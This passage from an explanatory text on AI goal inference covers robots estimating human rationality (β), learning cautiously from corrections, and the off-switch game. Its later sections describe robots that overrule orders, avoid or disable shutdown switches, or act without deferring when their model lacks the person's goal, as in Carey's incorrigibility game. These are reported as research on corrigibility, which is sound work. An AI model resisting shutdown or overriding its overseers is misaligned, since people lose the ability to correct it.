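Another approach is to estimate β, the model's parameter for how reliably a person chooses efficient actions. Most recognisers fix β in advance, but a low estimate can show that a goal explains the person's behaviour badly.

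Suppose Alice makes ten choices, each between an action that suits making coffee and one that would add 2 to the cost of making it. If she picks the coffee action nine times, the best-fitting β is about 1.1. If she picks it six times, β is 0.2, and if she picks it five times, β is zero, which means her choices have nothing to do with coffee. When the best-fitting β is low for every candidate goal, the true goal may be missing from the list.

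*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for a robot arm. The robot keeps a joint belief about β and the person's preferences, which are represented as weights on a few features. Doubling all the weights and halving β would give the same predictions, so the researchers fix the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable. If the most probable β falls below a threshold for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask the person what they meant, or ignore the input. Ignoring the input also follows from Bayes' rule, because at β = 0 every set of weights predicts the same behaviour, so the input can't change the robot's beliefs about them.

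In a test of the method, 12 people each guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

| What people tried to do | What the robot inferred from all 12 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | The right feature, with fairly high β |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No particular feature, with the lowest β |
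| The same, from another starting position | Slightly more support for the laptop, with low β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | The right feature, with reasonably high β |

The second and third rows involve a missing feature. From the second starting position, some people's movements away from their own body also kept the cup away from the laptop. After a single demonstration of that kind, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The method can therefore fail in the same way as "none of these", because a missing goal goes unnoticed if a known one happens to explain the behaviour.

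#### Learning less from actions that fit badly

This calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For that case, Bobu and colleagues had already developed a faster method in 2018, which compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the known features:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here ‖u‖² is the effort of the actual push, ‖u*‖² is the effort of the gentlest equivalent push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, which is seven for this arm. β̂ is 3.5 if the two efforts are 10 and 9, and 0.5 if they are 10 and 3. When the woman in the earlier example pushes the arm away from her body and it also drops slightly, a much gentler push straight down would have lowered it just as far. The estimate is therefore low, which suggests that she wasn't trying to lower the arm.

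The robot converts β̂ into a probability w that the push concerned a feature it knows about, using earlier pushes for which the researchers knew the answer. It then updates its weights θ by

θ′ = θ − α · w · (Φ_pushed − Φ_planned),

where α is the learning rate and the bracket is the change in the features along the arm's path. Ordinary learning corresponds to w = 1. If w is 0.1, the robot learns only about a tenth as much from the push.

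Twelve new participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the feature they wanted to correct was missing from the robot's model. In those tasks, the cautious method brought the arm's final behaviour significantly closer to what they had asked for than ordinary learning did (p = 0.001). When the feature was in the model, the two methods gave practically the same results. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the cautious robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

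This is to be expected, since the method prevents false lessons without teaching the true one. The study's conditions also favoured the method, because the researchers had learned what relevant and irrelevant pushes look like from labelled examples of similar corrections to the same kind of arm. A home assistant would have no such labels for goals its designers never thought of.

#### Erratic people and missing goals

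A low β can also mean that the person is acting erratically. If Alice is half asleep and keeps opening the wrong cupboards, no breakfast goal explains her actions well, and the same is true if she is arranging flowers. The robot should learn less from her actions in both cases, but it should do different things next. It could wait for clearer evidence about breakfast if she is sleepy, but waiting for that won't help if she is arranging flowers.

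Repeated observations can help separate the two. People in the demonstration study found it hard to show that they wanted the cup close to the table. The best path under the robot's model went straight down to the table and then along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration left the robot unsure, but all 12 together pointed to the right feature. When the feature was missing, combining the demonstrations lowered β further.

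Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set of hypotheses makes it harder to notice that a goal is missing. Each action may fit some hypothesis reasonably well, and it becomes clear only after many varied actions that no single hypothesis fits them all. An assistant with billions of candidate goals could therefore take longer to notice a missing goal than an assistant with four.

### Adding goals and features

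A robot that notices a goal is missing still doesn't know what that goal is. Elhadad and colleagues, whose system GRAIL uses a fixed list of goals, say that recognising goals outside the list would require extra tools for detecting novelty and discovering new goals. They leave this to future work.

Discovering goals from behaviour risks overfitting. After watching Alice for ten steps, a robot could invent the goal "fill the blue mug to two centimetres below the rim and put it to the left of the sink", which explains everything she has done. Many other invented goals would explain her actions equally well.

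If the 5 per cent prior for "none of these" is split equally among a million possible unlisted goals, each has a prior of 5 × 10⁻⁸. An invented goal that gives Alice's actions a likelihood of 10⁻³ then scores 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The random model with four actions per step scored about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a thousand times as much. An invented goal should therefore need much stronger evidence than one that was already on the list. A grammar could give simple goals a larger share of the prior, so that "put flowers in a mug" needs less evidence than the goal with the two centimetres.

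Alice can supply that evidence in a few words if the robot asks the right kind of question. Suppose "none of these" has a posterior of 0.94 and knowing her goal would save her 40 seconds. Asking "Coffee, cereal or juice?" then saves at most 0.06 × 40 = 2.4 seconds on average. Asking "What are you making?" could save up to 40 seconds if the robot can help with whatever she says, although she may take longer to answer. A robot that estimates the value of a question from the answers it already expects would miss this advantage, so it also needs to estimate how useful an unexpected answer would be.

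The robot then has to represent the new goal. A system that stores goals as text, such as Ma and colleagues' dialogue system, can do this immediately, though they don't claim that its beliefs converge on the right goals. A planner can use the new goal only if its model includes the relevant facts, such as whether there are flowers in the mug. Otherwise somebody has to add those facts and the actions that change them.

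Adding a feature is harder than adding a goal. When the woman pushes the arm away, she might care about its distance from her, its speed or its noise, and the robot can't tell which from one push. Bobu and colleagues note that a single correction provides very little data compared with the number of features that could be missing. Asking her what was wrong would narrow this down, but the robot would still need a sensor that can measure what she describes, and more examples to learn how much it matters to her.

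### Why an uncertain robot might defer

If the robot can't work out what the woman wants, it can at least stop when she tells it to, since it doesn't need to understand her reasons to defer to her. If it ignores a push it can't explain, it avoids learning something false, but it also returns to the path that made her push it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would choose to defer. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot sees a mug of water on the counter and plans to empty and wash it. There is a 0.8 probability that Alice has finished with the mug and a 0.2 probability that the water is for her flowers.

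| Robot's choice | Finished with the mug | Water is for flowers | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the mug at once | +10 | −20 | +4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | +10 | 0 | +8 |

Waiting is best because Alice lets the robot go ahead only if the plan is good for her. The argument has four premises:

- The robot's only aim is to do what is best for Alice.
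- It gives some probability both to the plan being good for her and to its being bad.
- She stops the robot exactly when the plan is bad for her.
- Waiting costs nothing, and her decision is the only further evidence the robot can get.

If all four hold, waiting is strictly better than acting or switching off, even if the robot is nearly certain that its plan is good.

#### When people make mistakes

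The third premise is the least realistic. If Alice makes the wrong decision with probability e, either by stopping a good plan or by allowing a bad one, the value of waiting becomes 8 − 12e, and the robot should wait only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that she has finished with the mug, that threshold falls to about 2 per cent. The more confident the robot is, the less often Alice can be wrong before acting without her becomes the better choice.

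Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose belief about the plan's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person is more likely to allow better plans. The second term is the robot's expected loss if it is overruled for no reason, as in a power cut. For a car driving a toddler to preschool, the first term is tiny, and the paper argues against giving such a young passenger an off switch.

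Simply making the robot less certain doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose good plans, and the loss grew with the number of plans available. Exaggerated doubt would therefore make an assistant with many possible ways to help much less useful.

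### Why deference can fail when it matters most

*The Off-Switch Game* leaves errors in the robot's model to future work, and a missing goal is one such error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty as a draw by Nature from a set of possibilities known to both players. A missing goal is a possibility that Nature can draw but the robot doesn't know about. If flowers aren't among the robot's candidates, it may conclude that Alice has certainly finished with the mug. Washing the mug immediately then has an expected value of 10. Waiting has the same value if Alice never makes mistakes, but only 9.9 if she is wrong 1 per cent of the time, so the robot washes the mug without waiting. The second premise fails because the robot is missing the goal that made it necessary to defer.

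In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model was missing features likewise overruled orders it should have followed, while a robot whose model had extra features was more obedient than one with the right model.

In one proposed test for missing features, the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether any set of preferences in its model would make each order the best choice. Suppose Alice asks for the middle one of three mugs, and the robot's model includes only their size and distance. One of the other mugs is 2 centimetres wider and 10 centimetres closer, and the third is 2 centimetres narrower and 10 centimetres further away. Whatever weight the model gives to size and distance, at least one of these two is as good as the mug she asked for. She may have made a mistake, or she may care about something else, such as the colour. If the model often fails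 to explain the first ten orders, the robot stays obedient. In simulations, the test improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot that checks for only some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has another kind. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, another name for the assistance game.) In one of his games, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and the person knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54, and it then takes the risky action whatever the person says. The person therefore gets the −50 outcome 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to their average result. Since no outcome is worth more than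 2, that average is negative whatever orders they give.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because a faulty robot values carrying on more than shutting down. If the designer hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. That strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot avoids the situations in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding it generously for shutting down makes robots without the fault shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it expects to lose works if avoiding the switch has a small disadvantage, but fails if avoiding it has even a small advantage.

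One reply is that Carey's robot doesn't know that its reward function might be wrong, and that a robot that did know could learn from the person's orders. Carey answers that guaranteeing deference this way would require the robot to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is intractable. He argues that designers should instead look for a shutdown mechanism that depends on less, such as one small verified module. A physical switch on a kitchen robot comes close to this if the robot can't block it or keep out of Alice's reach, but it protects her flowers only if she notices the robot's plan in time.

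#### When the robot has learned all it can

Even with a correct model, a robot that defers to a person only because her decisions are informative loses that reason once it has learned everything it can from her. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that the robot might also disable its switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide for itself. If Alice decides wrongly 10 per cent of the time, waiting for her decision about the mug is worth 6.8, while deciding alone is worth 8 if the robot can find out for certain what the water is for. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other information the robot can get as well as on its calibration. It adds that treating a person's decisions as informative is itself a design choice, a normative assumption that observation alone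 can't supply.

This is a problem when the robot's certainty is unjustified. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot whose estimates converge on the person's true preferences eventually obeys an order only when it is the best choice, which is good for the person if her orders are sometimes mistaken. But a robot whose list of possible goals omits the person's actual one can become just as certain, as it did about coffee while Alice was arranging flowers. The robot can't tell from its certainty alone which of these cases it is in.

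Interpreting actions as deliberate signals gives people more control, as Lazarski and Fisac showed with the block tower, but only over goals that the robot can already represent. A cruder safeguard is to set a minimum probability for "none of these". If the robot always allows a 5 per cent chance that washing the mug would do harm worth −20, washing it at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, where e is the chance that Alice is wrong. The robot therefore keeps deferring as long as Alice is wrong less than about 9.5 per cent of the time. This departs from Bayes' rule, because no amount of evidence can remove the last 5 per cent of doubt, and the robot would still check with Alice before washing a mug after she had said yes on a thousand mornings.
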